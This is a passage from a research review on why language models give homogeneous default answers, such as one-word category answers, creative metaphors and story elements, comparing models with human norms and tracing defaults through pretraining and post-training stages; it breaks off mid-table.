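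The ranking hardly changes when Parikh leaves each model's relatives out of the reference set used to score it. But the margins of error for models close together in the ranking overlap widely, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

### Repetition without agreement

A model can give the same answer repeatedly even when other models give different ones. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, and for the result of a coin flip, in four languages. In the median case, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time, but that answer often differed between models. Asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to say 47 and Llama 3.3 tended to say 53.

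Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models assign to each number, which removes sampling noise. For a number between 1 and 10, 7 was the most probable answer in 28 of 33 combinations of chat model and prompt format. People also favoured 7 in four older studies that Ansari cites, where 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number between 0 and 9. In the larger ranges Ansari tested, which went up to 100, no number was the most probable answer in more than 42% of the combinations.

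One explanation is that models agree when a category has an obvious best-known member, as trees and deserts do, and that otherwise each model has its own usual answer. Agreement on "serendipity" does not fit this well, since it is not an obvious example of a word.

Models also have some individual habits in the categories where they mostly agree. For example, a model that names petrichor as a smell, instead of the more common lavender, tends to name it again. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tried to identify 94 of the census models from their answers. The method compares new answers with a record of how often each model has given each answer before, and picks the model most likely to have produced them. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

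These habits tend to persist across runs. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) took 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly avoided the most common answer and ran each another 20 times. The median habit reappeared in 90% of runs, though asking for the answer in a data format changed many of the habits. Models can agree on most questions and still differ on enough of them to be told apart.

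### Compared with people

The census can be used to compare a population of models with a population of people, whereas the word association study compared single models with about a hundred people. Parikh took the human data from the American production norms of 2004, which record the share of people who named each item first. Twenty of the categories in the norms match the census.

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first responses. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. Models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said "orange" first, compared with only three of 828 model answers. "Tomato" was the first vegetable named by 11% of people but made up 0.2% of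 the models' answers, which may be because a tomato is botanically a fruit.

These figures count every run of every model, whereas each person answered once. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison using each model's most frequent answer as its single vote, in the 14 categories that had the full distribution of human answers. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

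Although 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given, models and people had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories. That is less agreement than the word association results suggested.

One of the two exceptions is trivial, since "doctor" was the first occupation for 33% of people and 32% of the models' answers. The other is countries. Two-thirds of the Americans named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers, with the rest spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. People tend to name the country they live in, and models have no home country. Countries also stand out in comparisons of people from different places. Kantner and Lindsay took the top Canadian answer in each category and correlated the share of Canadians who named it first with the share of Americans who did. The correlation was 0.74, and it rose to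 0.88 when they excluded countries.

### Limits of the human comparison

The people surveyed for the 2004 norms listed as many items as they could in 30 seconds, and Parikh used the first item on each list. The models gave only one word. According to Kantner and Lindsay, earlier research found that such differences have little or no effect on norms.

Models also don't match people when they produce lists themselves. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), models and people listed words beginning with F, and no model or combination of models covered the full range of human variation. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared which members of Italian categories people and models produce most readily, and found that they often differ. Bulldog was among the top five dogs for five of the models, although chihuahuas and dalmatians appear more often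 in text.

The human sample consists of American students from around 2004, so it is narrower than the models' potential users. First answers in other countries are partly the same. In *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,011 Australian adults aged 18 to 85. The most common first answers included apple, rose, diamond, chair and guitar, but the most common first bird was a parrot. Banana was the second most common first fruit, whereas the models' second choice was mango. Banks and Connell compared how often British and American participants named the same items first, and found a correlation of 0.63 across items that were named first in both countries. A sample from several countries would probably give more varied answers than the American students, which would widen the gap between people and models.

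The choice of categories, however, may overstate the gap between models and people. The 20 categories in the comparison tend to have obvious best examples, and the models' average modal share in them is higher than in a typical census category. The gap could be smaller for virtues or smells, for which the census has no human figures.

### What a one-word answer shows about a concept

Few people ask a model for one word, and the instruction itself could push models toward the same answers. To check this, Parikh also sent the requests without "Reply with one word only" and recorded the first answer chosen in each longer reply. "Oak" made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the answers in longer replies. The figures were 83% and 84% for "apple", 81% and 77% for "blue", and 93% and 85% for "rose".

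The instruction to answer in one word matters more for names. Picasso was the most common painter under that instruction, with 59% of the answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common in the longer replies. Models' individual scores also shifted, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two formats. The check therefore supports the census's findings about the models as a group better than its ranking of individual models.

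A model's usual first answer, like a person's, may not be the most typical example. Nearly all the models named Everest when asked for a mountain, and Everest is famous for its extreme height. The census measures the conceptual default for requests with no context. Context can give a model reason to answer differently, as when someone wants a tree for a small garden in Arizona, where an oak would be a poor suggestion.

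The census also covers only one kind of default, the choice of an example from a category, and only in English. Many of the choices a model makes for a user are about features or approaches, such as the size of a wedding or how to raise money for a business. A plan can also mention several options, so models that agree on the first may still differ on the rest.

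## Do models also converge in longer answers?

Different models often give similar longer answers, and on some prompts one idea dominates, but researchers dispute how general this is. Two paragraphs rarely match word for word, so the exact matching that works for a one-word answer like "oak" is of little use. Researchers instead have to measure how similar two texts are, and much of the dispute is about how to do that and what to compare the results with.

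### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington, *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect*, 2026). The researchers used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, for requests that allow many good answers. The resulting data set, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 requests in English. About 58% ask for creative content and 15% for brainstorming.

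For the main tests, 25 models each answered 100 of these requests 50 times. The temperature was 1, and at each step the software dropped the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 10% of the probability. An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each whole response into a single vector. The similarity of two responses is the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

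Multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products gives a · b, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. For comparison, response pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

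Some answers also shared wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, though models from one developer probably share much of their training.

The study's most prominent example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 responses in two dimensions and reported that they formed just two main clusters, a larger one of river metaphors and a smaller one of weaver metaphors.

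### Two clusters or one

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* with 15 mostly newer models and added eleven other topics, such as love, travel and silence. Jiang and colleagues also gave Schaeffer's team 2,150 of the original time metaphors, from 43 open models. These models belong to the larger set of more than 70 that the original study covered, but they are not the 25 behind the published plot.

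The plot uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and shows only the first two. In the new data, those two directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variation, and it took at least 60 to account for 90%. Two responses can therefore be close together in the plot and still be quite different. Clustering algorithms that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. The range is so wide that the exact number means little, but none of the algorithms found just two.

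Better evidence comes from reading the responses. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record what each response compares time to.

| Comparison | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 4.5% or less |
| Pickpocket or thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The newer models' shares add up to more than 100% because 132 of their 750 responses offered a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the other metaphors, including the weaver, were each rare. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, so the correction to the original study leaves the answers about as concentrated as before, or more so.

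However, models repeated themselves more about time than about any of the other eleven topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. These figures are rough because the labelling model could not classify about a fifth of the responses, but they suggest that a typical topic has one idea that is clearly the most common, though its share is well below the river's share for time.

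### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection is to the comparison with random pairs. Two randomly paired responses usually answer different requests. One may introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than these, whoever writes them, because they share a topic, some vocabulary and often a format.

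A harder test is to compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs in the original study's responses, Schaeffer and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the answers to 50 requests, and had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer to 15 requests.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
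|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

Answers with different ideas thus often pass the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues report average scores of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of different models, and the low end of that range is roughly what answers with different ideas score. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ, but it means that a score of 0.75 is little help in telling whether two models had the same idea.

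The average similarity score can vary little even when the overlap in ideas varies a lot. Suppose that two responses score 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they do not. The average for a group would then be 0.70 if every idea were different and 0.85 if all were the same. If 80% of the responses used the river and each of the others had an idea of its own, about 64% of pairs would share an idea, and the average would be 0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80. Responses that all express one idea in rather different words could also average 0.80.

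Part of the original effect remains under the harder test. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of same-request pairs still scored above 0.8. This is 1.9 times the share for pairs in different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labelled ideas. But the 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. The ratio is therefore better evidence of how often a model repeats itself than of how often different models give similar answers.

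Jiang and colleagues also measured agreement between models. For each request, they took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 from 25 models and counted how many models had produced them, which averaged about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. If the 50 were drawn at random, each model would have about a 12% chance of contributing none of them, so the expected number would be 25 × 0.88, or about 22. Eight is between the two, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently but answer the same request.

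Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may not capture all the ways creative answers vary. They also leave open why different models give similar answers.

### Similar meaning in different words

A single score for a whole response also hides how two texts differ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To check how well such measures match human judgement, they first had eight people rate 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat responses, with three ratings for each pair.

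Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar two responses were in meaning. A measure that uses the same embedding model but matches the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.61. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 90 pairs, but embedding similarity can be misleading for individual pairs. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet people rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

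Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 requests. For every measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (D_same), from different models (D_different) and from random pairs across all requests (D_random). They combined these into one score:

N = (D_random − D_different) ÷ (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 when two models' answers are as close to each other as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are only as close as random pairs.

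| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. Each model also has its own habits in how it opens and closes answers, how long it makes them and whether it uses headers. This fits the finding that researchers can tell models apart by their one-word answers even though the models agree on most of them.

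The 0.905 for embeddings is harder to interpret than the result for wording, because the random pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticized this same easy comparison, which raises N for any measure that responds strongly to topic. Wording was measured with BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. The overlap was 0.06 between different models and 0.16 between two answers from one model.

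### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, report that models' creative answers are becoming more similar. They gave the 100 Infinity-Chat requests and a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They then compared models from different developers that came out at around the same time. The average distance between answers, which is 1 minus the similarity, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the Infinity-Chat requests. The distance also fell in all 1,000 repeats of the analysis, which used different models to represent each developer.

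These results rest on embeddings alone and on one answer per model to each request. When Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, they also found that embedding distance between models fell, by 10%, but distance measured by sentence-by-sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Most of their 25 measures did not show models converging. The distance between models rose on 14, fell on seven and did not clearly change on four. Answers from the same model, however, became more alike on 17 measures.

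Some of the largest increases are in style, such as how a response closes, which has little to do with conceptual defaults. The measures of content give conflicting results, possibly because newer models' answers share more of their general theme but differ more in detail. The 15 models are also fairly small and vary in size and design from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the models that most people use. The one-word census found no consistent trend either.

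### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tasks to 22 models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, which PNAS Nexus published in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. One task was to list creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. Another was to build a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind after the last. The third was to name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible.

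The main comparison uses only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer do not inflate the measured agreement. The table gives the average embedding distance between two respondents' answers.

| Task | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

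Models' answers were more alike than people's on every task. But models scored slightly higher than people for originality on the creative uses and the unrelated nouns, and slightly lower on the chain of words. Patel and colleagues report that other researchers found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of models' lists of unrelated words. "Ocean" may be a good choice for any single list, but it adds no variety when nearly every list contains it.

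Phrasing could explain some of the gap, because models tend to write each use in a similar form. When Wenger and Kenett reworded their prompt so that models' answers were about as long as people's, the gap hardly changed. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size. Phrasing may therefore account for a good part of the difference in that task. It is less likely to explain the difference in the unrelated nouns task, where everyone gives ten single words.

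Because the participants took part online, some could have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett therefore compared the participants' answers with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety. However, all of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks call for short lists, which are closer to one-word answers than to long ones such as a wedding plan.

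### Comparisons with a web search

For factual subjects, researchers can compare a model's answers with what a person would otherwise have read. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright and colleagues (2025) broke models' answers into separate claims about the world and measured how varied the claims were. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), they tested 27 models on 155 topics, including marriage, nuclear weapons and K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, which produced about 70 million claims.

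Every model gave less varied information than a simple Google search. GPT-5's answers were the most varied, but still at least 18.7% less varied than the search results. This comparison avoids the problem of unrelated topics, since the model and the search cover the same subject, and it doesn't rely on one similarity score for a whole response.

Some of the additional claims on the web are wrong or irrelevant, so more variety is not always better for factual questions. Search results also come from many authors, so they resemble a group of people more than a single adviser. The gap therefore shows that a person who relies on a model is likely to see fewer different claims, but not how many of the missing claims were worth reading. Wright and colleagues also found that the variety of claims in models' answers has generally increased over time, which is another reason to doubt that models are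 steadily converging.

### The missing human answers

Nobody has published a matched set of human answers to open requests like those in Infinity-Chat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but left out the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. The lack of human answers matters for the time metaphor because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 85% of people who had to pick one metaphor also chose the river, the models would be reproducing a human habit. If only 31% did, the same share as named the oak first, the models would be narrowing the range considerably.

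The baselines that researchers have used so far cannot distinguish these two cases. Both would look like strong convergence when compared with answers about unrelated subjects, and both would show that one idea is common when compared with answers containing different ideas. Even identical answers are hard to interpret without human data, since many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word. It is well established that one idea can dominate the longer answers to some prompts, and there is good evidence that models' short creative lists vary less than people's. It is not established that longer answers generally collapse into a few ideas.

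The human answers should come from many people, one from each, because a model's 50 answers to 50 users replace what those 50 people might have written.

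## Where do a model's defaults come from?

Many of a chat model's defaults seem to begin as tendencies in the base model that post-training then strengthens. How common a word is in ordinary text explains much less about these defaults. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training matters most, partly because they measure variety in different ways.

### Word frequency

The simplest explanation, that models give the words they have seen most often, does not seem to fit most categories. Parikh tested it on the one-word census, using a lexicon that combines word counts from several collections of text. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in the lexicon, out of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", yet only four of the models' 828 vegetable answers were "potato". "Serendipity" ranks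 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick any word.

Word frequency also doesn't explain how dominant the favourites are. If models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the census's most common answers would have an average share of 12%, but their actual average was 63%. The gap was this large even though the test was biased towards the frequency explanation, since it considered only words that some model had given and counted every sense of a word, including "rose" as the past tense of "rise".

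Word frequency has some influence on a model's answers. Within a category, more common words tended to be given more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Frequency may affect which answers appear at all but have little to do with which one appears most often.

The test counts how often people write a word, not how often they use it as an example, so a model could still have learned its defaults from examples in its training text. People may write "potato" mostly in recipes and still choose "carrot" when they need an example of a vegetable. Counting phrases such as "vegetables like carrots" would test this possibility more directly.

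### Preferences in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined whether a model's favourite metaphors exist before post-training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general requests with answers, plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects to teach it the format "X is a Y". Then they asked it for 100 metaphors each about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model had a clear favourite for four of the five subjects, such as the river for time, although none of these favourites appeared in the 30 examples.

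In separate runs, they also added one metaphor for each subject to the training data. When they added the metaphor the model already used most often, it made up between 48% and 92% of the model's later answers, depending on the subject. When they added the model's sixth most common metaphor, the figure was between 1% and 12%. The model did not adopt metaphors about food, which it had never produced for these subjects. After training on a comparison of time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

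A model seems to need very little fine-tuning to adopt an idea its base model already favours, and more to adopt an implausible one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a favourite but cannot introduce one, which their own follow-up shows is too strong. In that follow-up, the model began to use the food metaphor about time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The training also went through the data up to 15 times, so the model may have been trained on even a single example repeatedly.

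They also tested base models. When the text began with only "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river. With that opening, the base version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 76%. So a model can show a strong default without post-training if the text sounds like an assistant.

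A base model's default may come from chatbots rather than from human writing. Recent pretraining data can contain conversations with chatbots, and a base model that reads "Happy to help" may continue as those chatbots would. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other models to converge. A base model and its chat version also have different favourites for some subjects, so the base model's preferences alone don't explain where defaults come from.

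### Supervised fine-tuning

A few developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training. Parikh ran the census on three such sets of copies, collecting 20 answers to each request from every copy, and counted how often each copy gave the most common answer among the 105 census models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
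|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three series the largest step came with supervised fine-tuning. This can be consistent with Fortier and colleagues, because a model's most likely answer may still be infrequent. A base model might output "oak" 23% of the time and "maple" 10%, with the rest spread over dozens of other trees and continuations that don't name a tree. Fine-tuning can make "oak" much more frequent without changing which tree is most common.

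Parikh checked this by measuring the probabilities each copy assigned to the census's top answers, about six in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the larger OLMo model, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the top answer's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%. This rise is much smaller than the one in the table, from 23% to 54%, so a good part of the table's rise probably comes from the model learning to give one of the usual answers, rather than favoring the most common one more strongly.

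A base model's preferences also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave two series of open models 15 random choices, such as picking a digit, and introduced each one in 100 ways, from playful to formal. The base model favoured 7 after one introduction and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's choices were nearly the same for every introduction, and they closely matched the base model's choices after one of the 100 introductions. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning then mostly moved more probability onto the same few options.

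Samanta and colleagues picked the closest match out of 100 after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers, so some resemblance was likely. But the loss of sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on that choice. Fine-tuning seems to take one of the base model's many sets of preferences and apply it to every request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the problem to instruction tuning. When asked to choose evenly among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

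"Serendipity" is a partial exception to the idea that fine-tuning only strengthens what is already there. The larger OLMo base model never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, but it fell to 7% after preference optimization and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of these show a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so the link between them and the model's answers is only suggestive. The two smaller models did not give the word at any stage.

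Later training can also change defaults a good deal. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share the same original pretraining run but were trained differently after it, and their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace a more elaborate default to its source. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using requests no more specific than "Write a story". About half of the stories had a lighthouse and 26.5% used the name Elias. The stories shared a set of eleven common words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "keeper", "clockmaker" and "librarian", and 88.3% contained at least one of them.

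The researchers then looked for the words in published novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data are public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Novels published from 2007 to 2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
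| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 20 times as common in the post-training stories as in novels, which points to post-training as a source. But it is 46 times as common in the models' own stories as in the post-training stories. The lighthouse is even harder to explain, since it is less than twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. Even that count overstates how often the defaults appear, because the words include "baker" and "mayor", which can appear in many kinds of stories. The proportion rises from 3.0% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, so the later stages may have had more influence than their small number of stories suggests.

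Hamilton and Mimno found stories that could have taught OLMo 3 the pattern, but they did not train a copy of the model without those stories to see whether Elias disappeared. OLMo's data also don't show where three closed models learned the same habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling this an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno stress that the number of stories doesn't account for the pattern. Many of the other post-training stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from those, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice.

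The finding fits reasonably well with Fortier and colleagues' experiments. A metaphor that was unlikely under the base model needed five to seven copies to take hold, and Hamilton and Mimno found thousands of stories, though in a far larger data set. "Elias" is also a plausible name for a character, whereas a sandwich is an odd image for time. If OLMo's base model already tended to use such names and settings when writing as an assistant, a few thousand examples could have had a disproportionate effect, as a single river metaphor did. If it did not, the story pattern would be a better example of post-training creating a default. Researchers could test this by giving the base model an assistant-style opening and counting how often Elias appears.

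### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference optimization could narrow a model's answers even if they were varied beforehand. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who compare answers slightly prefer familiar text for its own sake, and that training turns this preference into a strong default. Their explanation does not depend on the prompting method for which the paper is best known.

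For a given request, let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y. Text that resembles much of what the model has read gets a high probability, so p(y) can serve as a measure of familiarity. The reward that raters in effect give the answer is then

r(y) = q(y) + α · log p(y)

where q(y) is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximizes the average, over the new model's answers, of

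r(y) − β · log(π(y) ÷ p(y))

where β sets the penalty for moving away. This expression is the same as −β · log(π(y) ÷ (p(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β))), and its average is highest when π(y) is proportional to the quantity it is divided by:

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Now substitute the reward from the first formula. The familiarity term becomes exp((α ÷ β) · log p(y)), which is p(y) raised to the power α ÷ β. Together with the p(y) that was already there, this gives

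π(y) ∝ p(y)ᵞ · exp(q(y) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If raters prefer familiar text at all, α is positive and γ is greater than 1. The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so it cancels out, and the new model's probabilities for those answers are the base model's raised to the power γ and rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a base model names an oak, a maple or a pine with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three are equally good answers. If α equals β, γ is 2, so each probability is squared, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table. If α is three times β, γ is 4.

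| Power γ | Oak | Maple | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The effect is the same as setting the temperature to 1 ÷ γ, except that training builds it into the model. The answers keep their order, which fits Parikh's finding that chat models' top answers tend to rank first in base models too.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. As an answer went from one standard deviation less probable than the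 other to one standard deviation more probable, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check on four preference datasets. Five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so that dataset's results aren't evidence about human preferences.

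The bias appears to be real, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and if clear writing is also more probable under a base model, α partly reflects real quality. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they use the average probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. Finally, this kind of familiarity is a property of a text's wording, which differs from typicality in Rosch's sense, and the experiments didn't test how people choose between members of a category, such as an oak and a maple.

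The derivation does not cover supervised fine-tuning, where the largest step in the census's three series occurred, but it may apply there indirectly. Developers often use other chat models to write the fine-tuning examples, and those models have usually been through preference optimization. A new model could then pick up their narrowed preferences before any rater sees its answers.

### Which stage removes the most variety

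In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) provided early evidence that preference training reduces variety in how models treat concepts. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which only one model of each pair had been through preference training. One task was to name the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. They simulated 150 people by changing the temperature or adding descriptions of different people to the prompt, and collected two answers per word from each simulated person.

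Asking twice helps to separate two kinds of variety. If people's two choices differ as much as the choices of two strangers do, they may all share the same vague association. If each person is fairly consistent but differs from others, the population holds different associations. The score for a word is therefore the average over people of

|difference between a person's two choices − average difference between people| ÷ √2

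Real people scored 15.82 on average, and no model reached that level. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than those without it. This difference was statistically clear but small compared with the human score.

In the other task, models answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of a finch. Preference training lowered this probability by about 0.08 on average, though models based on Google's Gemma did not follow the pattern. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The models' probabilities generally did not rise for politicians, so they also failed to reflect which concepts people disagree about more.

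Some later work finds most of the loss at the same stage. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and preference optimization reduces it. After preference optimization, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. An older study by Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human preferences made summaries less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that, in the same study, this training made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

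The disagreement with the census comes partly from what each study compares. Nearly all of Murthy and colleagues' comparison models had been through supervised fine-tuning, so the study could not detect a loss at that stage. Parikh starts from base models, which don't reliably answer questions, and this makes the change measured at the first step larger. The measures also differ. Parikh counts how often a model gives the answer that other models give, while Liu groups one model's answers by meaning. A model could repeat itself more without moving closer to the others. Later stages may also have less variety to remove from one-word answers than from long ones.

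But the results can differ even with a single measure. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of OLMo 3, Think and Instruct, through the same three training stages, with different data for each version. Think learns to reason at length before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The researchers measured variety by the distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to each request, on 15 tasks including summaries, stories and mathematics. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

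| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
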